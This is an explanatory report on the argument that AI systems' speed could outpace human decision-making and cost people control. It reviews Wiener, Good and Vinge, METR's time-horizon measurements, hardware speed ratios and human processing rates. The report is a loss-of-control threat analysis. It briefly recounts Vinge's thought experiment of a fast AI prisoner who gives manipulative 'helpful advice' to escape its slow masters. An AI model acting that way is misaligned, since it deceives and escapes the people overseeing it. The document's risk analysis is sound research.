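# The speed gap between AI and human decision-making

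## The argument and its premises

AI systems already do some kinds of work faster than people can, and developers release more capable ones every few months. Parliaments, courts, companies and voters have not sped up to match. Some writers conclude that people could lose control over their future without any machine having to defeat them, because events would be over before anyone had decided how to respond.

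A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. A driver who needs one second to notice a stalled lorry and reach for the brake travels 28 metres before braking begins. If the lorry is 25 metres away, the quality of the brakes makes no difference. The reaction window, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the point after which nobody can correct it, closes before the driver's foot moves. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used much the same example, with a wall in place of the lorry, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

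### Three meanings of speed

People use "speed" to mean at least three things in this discussion. Operating speed is how fast an AI system thinks and acts once it is running. If an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools) repairs a program in ten minutes and a programmer would need two hours, its speed ratio on that job is twelve. Development pace is how fast new systems become more capable, measured in calendar time. The pace of social change is how fast jobs, markets, weapons and elections change as a result.

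Operating speed, development pace and the pace of social change can vary independently. Running an old model on faster chips raises its operating speed without improving its abilities. A new model can solve harder problems than its predecessor but take longer over each one. Either can happen without a hospital or a ministry changing any of its procedures. Evidence about operating speed is therefore not necessarily evidence about development pace or social change, which is easy to forget when one word covers all three.

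The most complete short statement of the argument is *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page that Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote for the research group AI Impacts in 2024. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) The page's list of speeds also includes the rate at which AI systems might produce other new technologies, such as weapons. This report instead counts that rate among the consequences of AI, along with social change.

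### From Wiener to Vinge

Wiener disputed the view that people can always intervene in a machine they have built, because he worried about how fast machines operate. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they make, but by then it may have finished its task, and their criticism would come too late to prevent any damage.

Wiener borrowed an illustration from neurology. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the patient gets no information about the position of the limbs. Someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to press it is in much the same state. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The cause of his ruin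 is the detection delay, the time between an event and the moment someone responsible learns of it. If that delay is long enough, even a slow machine can do the damage. Wiener advised people who start a machine too fast to interfere with to be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1966) focused instead on the pace of development. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument requires only that the machine design well, not that it think quickly. Good thought it more likely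 than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early. It treats the danger as secondary, in a proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the speed at which machines operate to the pace of development. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and from the human point of view the result might be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge expected the technical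 means to create such machines within thirty years and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used a thought experiment to isolate the effect of speed. A prisoner is confined to a house with limited access to data, and his masters think a million times more slowly than he does, so a year of his thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Yet he called this only "weak superhumanity". He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live the equivalent of a thousand years without gaining any human insight. The comparison of people and AI to prehistoric people and modern society is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that people are slower than AI or that they are less able.

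### Measuring development pace

Good and Vinge had no series of measurements for machine ability of this general sort. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since built one. Its measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity first do a set of tasks against the clock. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes a person. In simplified notation:

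p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t = h.

METR (2026) used this method to estimate the 50% horizon at under four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes). A few weeks later, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting point and on which tasks are in the set.

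| Period | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over the whole period, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR suspected a faster rate for 2024, with a doubling time of perhaps four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of about eleven if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of sixty-four if it doubles every four.

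A two-hour time horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it works quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states explicitly that the horizon measures task difficulty. If every model ran at half its present speed and still finished within the test's limits, the horizons would stay the same.

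The trend has held up better than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in human working times included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

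But a steady doubling time need not mean steady growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of that two-to-thirty-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so part of the fast rise since 2023 may have required little improvement in ability.

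AI agents succeed less often on real work than on test tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded in October 2026 on an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's test tasks, a model from late 2025 already had even odds of success at lengths beyond five hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He has a good case that they overstate it, but a weaker one that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's two success rates were only 23% and 13% in March. Judgment seems to be the main weakness. One task in the METR evaluations reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026)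 was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

There is now some evidence on Good's loop, in which AI speeds up the making of AI. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded, in the words of Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that development there is "very, roughly, twice as fast as in previous years", judging by scores on well-specified tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can see little of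 the data behind METR's judgment. Anthropic's researchers also mostly use the models as assistants, which is some way short of a machine designing its successor unaided.

### The four premises

Grace, Young and Hart begin their reconstruction with rapid change. The version below adapts theirs but starts one step earlier, with operating speed, to make the link between fast machines and fast events explicit.

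1. AI systems work much faster than people.
2. This makes consequential events come faster.
3. People and institutions need time to choose well, and nobody can speed them up enough.
4. If people stop choosing what happens, the outcome is likely to be bad for them.

If all four premises hold, handing more and more of the world's work to AI systems will probably end badly for people, even if no system is hostile.

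Premise 1 concerns operating speed, so METR's doubling times do not bear on it directly. METR provides more direct evidence when it says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. But failed attempts and checking also take time, and METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

Premise 2 is that fast work leads to fast events. The objection is that some steps cannot be sped up, and these bottlenecks limit the speed of the whole process. AI Impacts expresses a more general uncertainty about whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other classes of technology. Rapid AI development could also cause trouble even if no single system is fast. The AI Impacts page quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued in 2021 that if little calendar time separates the first significant "warning shots"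 (early incidents that reveal a danger) from highly capable agents, researchers and decision-makers will have less time to act on the evidence.

Premise 3 rests on a fairly modest idea of control, which includes noticing a problem and responding before it grows, adjusting course, preparing for trouble, and understanding a situation well before choosing a response. All of these take time. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, opens its shorter version of the argument with Tetris, where blocks fall faster and faster until the player can no longer place them, even though the player gets no worse and the rules stay the same. The objection is that AI may not only speed up the risks but also help people detect and respond to them faster, which the Tetris player has no help in doing. The word "enough" also ties this premise to the previous one, because how much faster institutions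 would have to become depends on how fast events actually come.

Premise 4, the least technical, faces two objections. First, AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether intentional steering plays a large role in the survival of civilisations. If it never did, losing it would matter less than the premise implies. Second, people who follow Wiener's advice and settle a machine's purpose beforehand have made a choice, even if they take no part in what the machine does afterwards, so it may be wrong to describe them as "not choosing".

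AI Impacts lists two more objections, which apply to the argument as a whole. The first is that the destruction of humanity would be extremely rare, so anyone who predicts it should face a high burden of proof, higher than for smaller catastrophes. The second is that the same reasoning seems to support concern about a wide range of technologies, and it isn't clear that this reasoning identifies the ones worth worrying about.

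## How much faster AI systems think and act

Estimates of AI systems' speed relative to people range from less than one (slower than people) to ten million times faster. The estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than this range suggests. The largest compare the speed of computer parts with that of brain parts, while the smaller ones compare how long finished work takes, which is the subject of premise 1.

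### Ten million and one million

One source of the ten-million figure is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 hertz (200 signals a second) and the clock rate of a modern processor at about 2 gigahertz (two billion ticks a second). The division is simple:

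2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000

Bostrom drew a fairly narrow conclusion there, which was that a brain whose parts are this slow cannot get through a long chain of steps quickly. In under a second, it can perform not much more than a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. It compensates by doing many things in parallel, but many important algorithms cannot be divided up that way. This does not imply that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, though some later writers have treated the figure as a possible ratio of thinking speeds, sometimes with slow-motion videos to show how people might look to such a machine.

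Bostrom compared the speed of signals in the brain with the speed of light. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres a second or less. Light travels at 300 million metres a second, which is at least 2.5 million times as fast. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, the brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet this requirement.

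In a 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, considered a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so such a mind would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. Vinge's example of a prisoner whose masters think slowly relies on the same arithmetic. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave a physical basis for the figure. The fastest known neurons fire 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. The two thought it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, at the same size and with the same software. Such a brain would do a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours.

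They also gave a less extreme example, in which a copy of a human brain runs on a computer at a thousand times normal speed. One second in the room is about 17 minutes for the copy, so it finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug falls. Both examples concern what physics might allow for a copied human brain, which nobody has built and which works quite differently from a language model.

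The hardware ratios are also suspect for a simpler reason, which is that they depend heavily on which neuron firing rate is used. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that an average neuron in the human brain fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second, since most neurons are silent most of the time. Using that estimate instead of Bostrom's 200 raises the ratio to between one billion and twenty billion, while using the 1,000 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky used lowers it to two million. The ratio can therefore vary by a factor of ten thousand for the same chip and the same person thinking the same thoughts, which a measure of thinking speed should not do.

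The choice of axon matters in the same way. BioNumbers' *Axon diameter and conduction velocity* gives a range for monkeys from 0.3 to 120 metres a second. Faster axons need more space, and the fastest take up about 40,000 times as much volume per unit of length as the slowest. Computers also face tradeoffs when they run faster, and these explain most of the difference between the clock ratio and a model's working speed.

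### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a GPU (a chip that does many calculations at once and that developers use to run AI models). Its clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second, but the chip can read or write its nearest memory only about every 30 ticks, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350 ticks.

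A language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine large tables of numbers. Because of the memory delays and other overheads, even the smallest of these takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the whole chip busy takes about 100. The model has to do them in order, since each layer of the network works on the results of the layer before. Erdil assumes about 100 layers with two multiplications each:

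200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

In those 20 milliseconds the model produces one token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English. It can't start on the next token until it has produced that one, so it is limited to about 50 tokens a second, which Erdil describes as not too far from human reading speed.

His numbers also show where the ten million goes. The speed ratio for writing depends on how fast each side ticks and on how many ticks each side needs for a word:

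speed ratio = (machine ticks per second / neuron ticks per second) × (neuron ticks per word / machine ticks per word)

A language model that takes 20 milliseconds per token on an Nvidia A100 chip produces words about 15 times as fast as a person speaking 150 words a minute. The chip's clock runs about 7 million times as fast as a neuron firing 200 times a second, but the chip uses many more cycles per word, which offsets nearly all of this advantage. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, it takes about 38 million clock cycles to produce a word, while the neuron can fire only 80 times in the 0.4 seconds the person takes to say one.

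Engineers could recover some of the lost speed by building faster machines. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, a computer could do the same computation in a millionth of the time if it applied a million times the computing power per second. Erdil estimates that the brain performs around 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, the A100's successor. An H100 draws 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20. Running one mind at a million times the speed would take a million H100s, which would draw 700 megawatts, about as much as a large power station supplies.

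All of that power turns into heat, and the chips also have to communicate. If the fastest neurons fire once a millisecond, a millionfold speed-up leaves one nanosecond per step. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a machine whose parts all exchanged signals at every step could not be much bigger than that. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's sped-up brain would be small enough at its original size, but a million H100s would not, and no present cooling system could remove 700 megawatts of heat from a space that small.

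A commenter on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, thought this was too pessimistic. The engineer said designers could give every connection in a network its own circuit, so that numbers wouldn't have to move through shared ones. By the engineer's estimate, a model the size of GPT-3.5 would then run one or two million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. Erdil answered that a chip built this way for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would limit its clock speed to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer replied that signals wouldn't have to cross the whole machine in each clock cycle, because each layer could have its own cluster of chips.

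They did not settle the point, but the engineer conceded that nobody would build such a machine for now, because the same chips earn more when many users share them at slower speeds. On that view, the speed of today's models is partly a commercial choice, and a buyer with enough money and a reason to hurry could pay for faster ones.

A more cautious version of the hardware argument assumes that a processor needs 1,000 clock ticks to do the work of one neural signal. With Bostrom's figures, the processor would still be 10,000 times faster than the neuron. That ratio may be a fair guess for a brain-like program on future hardware, but it is several hundred times too high for present language models.

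Erdil goes too far in the other direction when he concludes that there is "no meaningful sense in which machine learning models today think faster than humans do". He reasons that the brain's raw computing capacity would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But no brain can use its capacity that way. Someone who has to answer a machine's letter cares how long the machine took to write it, and can't use their brain's spare capacity to reply any faster. In the comments, Erdil himself allows that models write text about twenty times faster than a quick typist, which is a meaningful sense of "faster" for most purposes.

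### An estimate from current models

A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words a second. A person who speaks at 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words a second, so the model is about 30 times as fast.

Measured speeds can replace the round figure of 100. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, the August 2026 version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's flagship model writes 78.1 tokens a second. That is nearly 59 words a second, about 23 times as fast as a person speaks. The model's longest allowed output is 384,000 tokens, which it would take 82 minutes to write and a person would take 32 hours to say aloud.

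Other models are faster or slower, partly because developers trade speed against quality. A model with fewer layers generates each token faster but tends to write worse. Still, 78 tokens a second is not far above the 50 that Erdil calculated for an older chip, while the time horizons that METR measures have grown many times over. A rough calculation and a single measurement are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that models have become much more capable without writing much faster.

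Tokens per second also exclude some of the wait for an answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as the tokens received per second while the model is generating, after the first chunk has arrived. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and DeepSeek's model does so by default. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 75-word answer at 78.1 tokens a second, it takes 129 seconds. A person who already knows the answer can say it in 30 seconds, so the model takes about four times as long. If the person first has to think for an hour, the model is 28 times faster. The model's writing speed is the same in both cases, so the ratio of writing speeds is a poor guide to the ratio of problem-solving speeds.

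Defenders of the speed argument can reasonably reply that they don't need a ratio of ten million, because a ratio of 100 would support most of their argument. At a ratio of 100, an AI system gets through nearly two years of work while a committee deliberates for a week. At ten million, it would get through almost 200,000 years of work, but the committee would be too late in both cases.

The number 100 is also fairly realistic, at least for writing. A model that writes at about 23 times the speed of speech for all 168 hours of a week produces about 98 times as many words as a person who talks through a 40-hour working week.

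The reply works against anyone who thinks that refuting the ten million figure refutes premise 1. But the size of the ratio still affects what people can do. At a ratio of 100, an organisation could in principle put 100 people on the work, if the work divides among them. At a ratio of ten million, most countries would not have enough people. A ratio of 100 also leaves people time to respond to many fast events, for example by making a telephone call, because a process that would have taken people 100 hours might still take the machine an hour.

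### The human rate of thought

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), estimates that people process about 10 bits of information a second when they perceive, decide and act. One bit is the information in the answer to a well-chosen yes/no question. The estimate draws on measurements made over most of a century. The paper also argues that most people are mistaken in feeling that they think faster than they talk, which would make speech a fair measure of the speed of thought. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* compares the 10 bits with a high-quality video stream, which carries roughly 8 million bits a second.

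The game of Twenty Questions can be used to estimate the speed of human thought. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one thing among 2^20, or about a million. If a player can think of any one of a million things within a few seconds, the player processes about 20 bits in that time, or 10 bits a second at most.

Only differences that matter to the task count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the point with typing: a different key changes the text and carries information, but a harder press on the same key does not, and neither does a blink between keystrokes. An expert types 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, and with about one bit of information per character because English is so predictable, this comes to

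2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

The limit may be how fast people can move their fingers. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, which separates perception from movement because the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits a second for perception alone. Champions who memorise the order of a pack of cards reach nearly 18 bits a second. Players of StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, manage about 10 and top Tetris players about 7, so the player in AI Impacts' Tetris illustration has very little room to speed up.

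The survey also lists higher rates, 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, so "about 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Estimates for speech also differ. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a rate of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word of English conversation is and found only 13 bits a second. The second figure is lower because it accounts for context, which lets a listener guess much of what is coming.

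This dispute matters little for the comparison with AI, because the number of bits assigned to each word applies to both sides and cancels out. Measured as Zheng and Meister measure the typist, DeepSeek's model produces about 293 bits a second, about 29 times the typist's 10. Dividing the model's 59 words a second by the typist's two gives about the same ratio.

The research adds no new ratio for writing, but it gives a reason to accept the old one, because it suggests that people don't think much faster than they speak. Zheng and Meister apply this to Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink partly to connect brains to computers at a higher rate. They predict that his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. If they are right, better interfaces will do little to close the gap.

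*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports an objection to the 10-bit figure from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. The objection seems strong if the figure is meant to measure everything a person does, but it hardly affects the case for oversight, since people approve budgets and read incident reports deliberately. Their account may also help explain why walking and grasping feel effortless to people and have been so hard for robots.

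Zheng and Meister expect machines to outpace people at every task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". They say people sharing the roads with self-driving cars will then be like snails on a highway. Their conclusion does not necessarily follow, because extra computing power can go into larger models or more copies of the same model, and neither makes a single copy think faster.

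### Serial speed and throughput

Serial speed is how fast one copy of a system gets through steps that depend on each other. Throughput is how much work all the copies finish together in a given time. Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second applies only to serial speed, because the chip can work on many other users' requests during the 20 milliseconds each token takes.

Suppose a job takes one copy W hours, and a share s of the work has to happen in order, each step waiting for the last. If N copies divide the rest perfectly, the time T is

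T = W × (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of a 100-hour job has to be done in sequence, ten copies of an AI system can finish the job in 19 hours. With 30,000 copies, it takes about 11 seconds more than ten hours. Adding more copies can't bring the time below ten hours, but making each copy faster can. If each copy also worked 23 times faster, the ten hours would shrink to about 26 minutes.

AI systems differ most from people in that they can be copied. AISafety.info points out that the computing power a developer uses to create one model can then run huge numbers of copies of it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that, without hardware limits, a population of AI systems could double in minutes or hours. Each copy starts with all the original's knowledge, so it doesn't need the training that a new employee does.

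Human groups also lose time to coordination. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. There are exceptions, such as when someone steals chewing gum from a shop and a single employee responds at once on the company's behalf. Bostrom suggests that a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the usual coordination problems. Such a group could add members without the friction of a large staff, but this would not make each member faster.

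In September 2026, Anthropic counted roughly 30,000 of its agents working at the same time. If each wrote without pause at the speed of DeepSeek's model, together they would produce about 1.8 million words a second, as many as 700,000 people talking at once. The true figure is surely lower, because agents spend much of their time waiting for tools and test results. Running more agents also doesn't help any one of them finish its task sooner, unless the others can take over part of it.

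Some work is easy to divide among many AI agents. In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, his program for running software written in JavaScript. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different setting, such as another programming language, while keeping what it does. Agents can work out most of what the new version should do by looking at the old one, so many of them can work on different files without waiting for each other.

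That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. If a line averages 30 characters, an expert typist at ten keystrokes a second would need about 446 hours to type the code once, or eleven working weeks of nonstop typing. A programmer who also had to understand the code would need far longer, though nobody has measured how long.

If we again assume about ten tokens a line, the whole port comes to 5.4 million tokens, which a single copy of DeepSeek's model could write in 19 hours. Writing the code therefore cannot account for most of the eleven days, even if one copy wrote all of it. The remaining time presumably went on reading, reasoning, running tests, fixing failures, and waiting for people. The port is strong evidence of high throughput on work where a standard of success already exists. It is little evidence of how fast the same agents would design a new program, where later decisions have to wait for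 earlier ones.

### Where AI is slower or fails

The best general figure for whole pieces of work is METR's finding that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is much less than 23 times faster. Part of the difference must be time spent on things other than writing, such as waiting for a program to run, and part is writing that doesn't help complete the task.

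Failure lowers the ratio further. If an agent is R times faster at each attempt and succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so the ratio falls to R × p. An agent with a ratio of ten that succeeds 35% of the time, as OpenAI's agents recently did on research tasks of four to eight hours, would have an effective ratio of 3.5. Even this is generous, because it assumes that noticing each failure takes no time and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a task is beyond the agent's abilities, retrying will not help, however fast each attempt is.

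Another commenter on Erdil's post claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil called this a tautology, because it depends on when people are willing to say that AI has succeeded. He also gave a counterexample from 1997, when chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only with orders of magnitude more time to think. Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, needed a supercomputer to play at that level at normal speed. Future AI systems may therefore match people in quality some years before they match them in speed.

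Robots were another exception in the same discussion, since they were usually much slower than people at the physical tasks a humanoid robot might do. Arithmetic is at the opposite extreme, and Erdil puts the machine's advantage there at ten orders of magnitude or more. The table takes its writing speeds from DeepSeek's model. A ratio below one means the person is faster.

| Activity | Person | AI system | Speed ratio |
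|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 32-bit numbers | Slow work on paper | A tiny fraction of a second | 10 billion or more |
| Writing, compared with typing | 2 words a second | 59 words a second | 29 |
| Writing, compared with speaking | 2.5 words a second | 59 words a second | 23 |
| METR test tasks that the agent completes | Minutes to hours | A fraction of that time | Several |
| Porting Bun, all agents together | At least 446 hours, for the typing alone | 264 hours | At least 1.7 |
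| Giving a known answer of 75 words | 30 seconds | 129 seconds, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.23 |
| Top-level chess on an ordinary computer, 1997 | Normal playing time | Orders of magnitude longer | Far below 1 |
| Physical tasks for a humanoid robot | Normal working speed | Usually much slower | Below 1 |
| OpenAI research tasks of four to eight hours | 4 to 8 hours | Fails on about 65% | None where it fails |

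## The comparison with prehistoric people

Even a modest speed ratio adds up over the years, and some people conclude that AI will leave humanity as far behind as modern society has left the Stone Age. It isn't clear who first made this comparison, and people use it to make at least two claims. Some mean that fast AI systems will do so many years' worth of thinking that people alive today will seem prehistoric by comparison. Others mean that people are already prehistoric, however fast AI is, because their instincts and institutions are much older than the technology they have to manage.

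### Thousands of years of thinking

An essay on the technology site HackerNoon is typical of the popular version of this comparison. Its writer imagines an AI system that is no more intelligent than a person but so much faster that it gets through the equivalent of 500,000 years in six months. Humanity took about 200,000 years to get this far, so the writer argues that within days people would be unable to compete. The writer concludes that people are "worse than cavemen" unless they connect their brains to machines.

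The neuroscientist Sam Harris (2016) did a similar calculation in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* In Digitalcast's transcript, Harris imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He says that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in one week.

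Both calculations treat a hardware ratio of one million as a ratio of thinking speeds. A current model writes 23 times as fast as a person speaks, and at that ratio a week of running would produce about five months of work.

The last Ice Age ended about 12,000 years ago. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as people would do 12,000 years of human thinking in 120 years, during which a country that votes every four years would hold thirty elections. At 1,000 times human speed, the system would need 12 years, and at a million times, about 4.4 days.

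But one mind thinking for 12,000 years would not match what humanity did in that time, because millions and later billions of people were alive at once. Even if only five million people had been alive at any moment, which is far too low for most of the period, they would have lived a total of 60 billion years. One mind with a speed ratio of a million would need 60,000 calendar years to match that.

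The technology writer Venkatesh Rao thinks that such totals greatly exaggerate what people have learned, since most people live much as their neighbours do. A town of 10,000 people accumulates a million years of life in a century, but Rao guesses that only about 230 of those years are distinct. He estimates that all of human history contains perhaps tens of thousands of years of distinct experience. He doesn't derive this number, and he admits making up some of the others in his essay. The table uses 50,000 years as an example from his range.

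| Speed ratio | 12,000 years | 50,000 years (distinct experience, after Rao) | 60 billion years (all lives, low estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 520 years | 2,200 years | 2.6 billion years |
| 100 | 120 years | 500 years | 600 million years |
| 1,000 | 12 years | 50 years | 60 million years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 days | 18 days | 60,000 years |

These times are for a single mind, and copies would shorten them. If 30,000 copies with a ratio of 100 could divide the thinking perfectly, they would get through 50,000 years of thinking in six days and 60 billion years in 20,000 years. The result therefore depends more on how much of human life counts as progress, which nobody has a good way to measure, than on any measured speed.

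### What separates prehistoric people from modern ones

Prehistoric people probably did not think more slowly than people do now. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) presumes that early humans had roughly the same potential to learn modern language, science and mathematics, but lacked a culture that could teach them these things. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Ian Morris gave the example of Sungir, north-east of Moscow, where people buried their dead 32,000 years ago in costumes covered with thousands of beads cut from animal bones and teeth. They also spent hundreds of hours straightening mammoth tusks. Morris said that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would take them for those of a powerful chief and his family.

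Morris presents Sungir as a bizarre exception, so it is weak evidence about prehistoric life in general. But it does suggest that people could plan and organise long projects many thousands of years before cities or writing existed.

The comparison has a serious problem. If thinking speed isn't what separates prehistoric people from modern ones, the gap between them is not evidence of what a difference in thinking speed would do.

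Morris's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that growth sped up after the invention of farming because people came together in cities and could record what they knew, and because more of them had time to look for new ideas. Vinding adds tools to this list. Telescopes and particle accelerators improved people's knowledge, which let them build better tools. He thinks a human brain doesn't accomplish much in isolation. An AI system that only thought for 12,000 years would have none of these advantages. It would also need experiments, many of which take the same amount of time however fast the system thinks.

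A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar point about the European conquest of the Americas. The commenter writes that Europeans were not inherently smarter than the people they met, but they brought muskets, cannons and diseases. Without their tools, they would have needed decades to build guns from scratch. This is a better parallel than cavemen because the two sides lived at the same time and could affect each other. It isn't entirely comforting, because the side with more accumulated equipment won without having better brains, and an AI system that acquired the equipment might not need better brains either.

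Another difference is that people build, train and power AI systems, whereas prehistoric people did none of this for modern society. An AI company can choose what its models learn from, test them before release and cut off their electricity. These powers are of little use to someone who notices a problem too late, and they may weaken as AI systems do more of the building themselves. But they are a reason to expect people to have more influence over AI than prehistoric people had over modern society.

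### Starting from the human record

Defenders of the comparison can reply that an AI system would not have to repeat human history, since it would start with the results. The HackerNoon writer imagines the machine adding its half a million years of knowledge to everything people already know. Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Rao thinks it matters most that a model can learn from the raw data of many lives at once, whereas a student gets only the conclusions that a teacher has reached and can explain.

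AI systems can also produce new experience. Rao's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. He observes that machines displaced centuries of human tradition in chess and Go within weeks.

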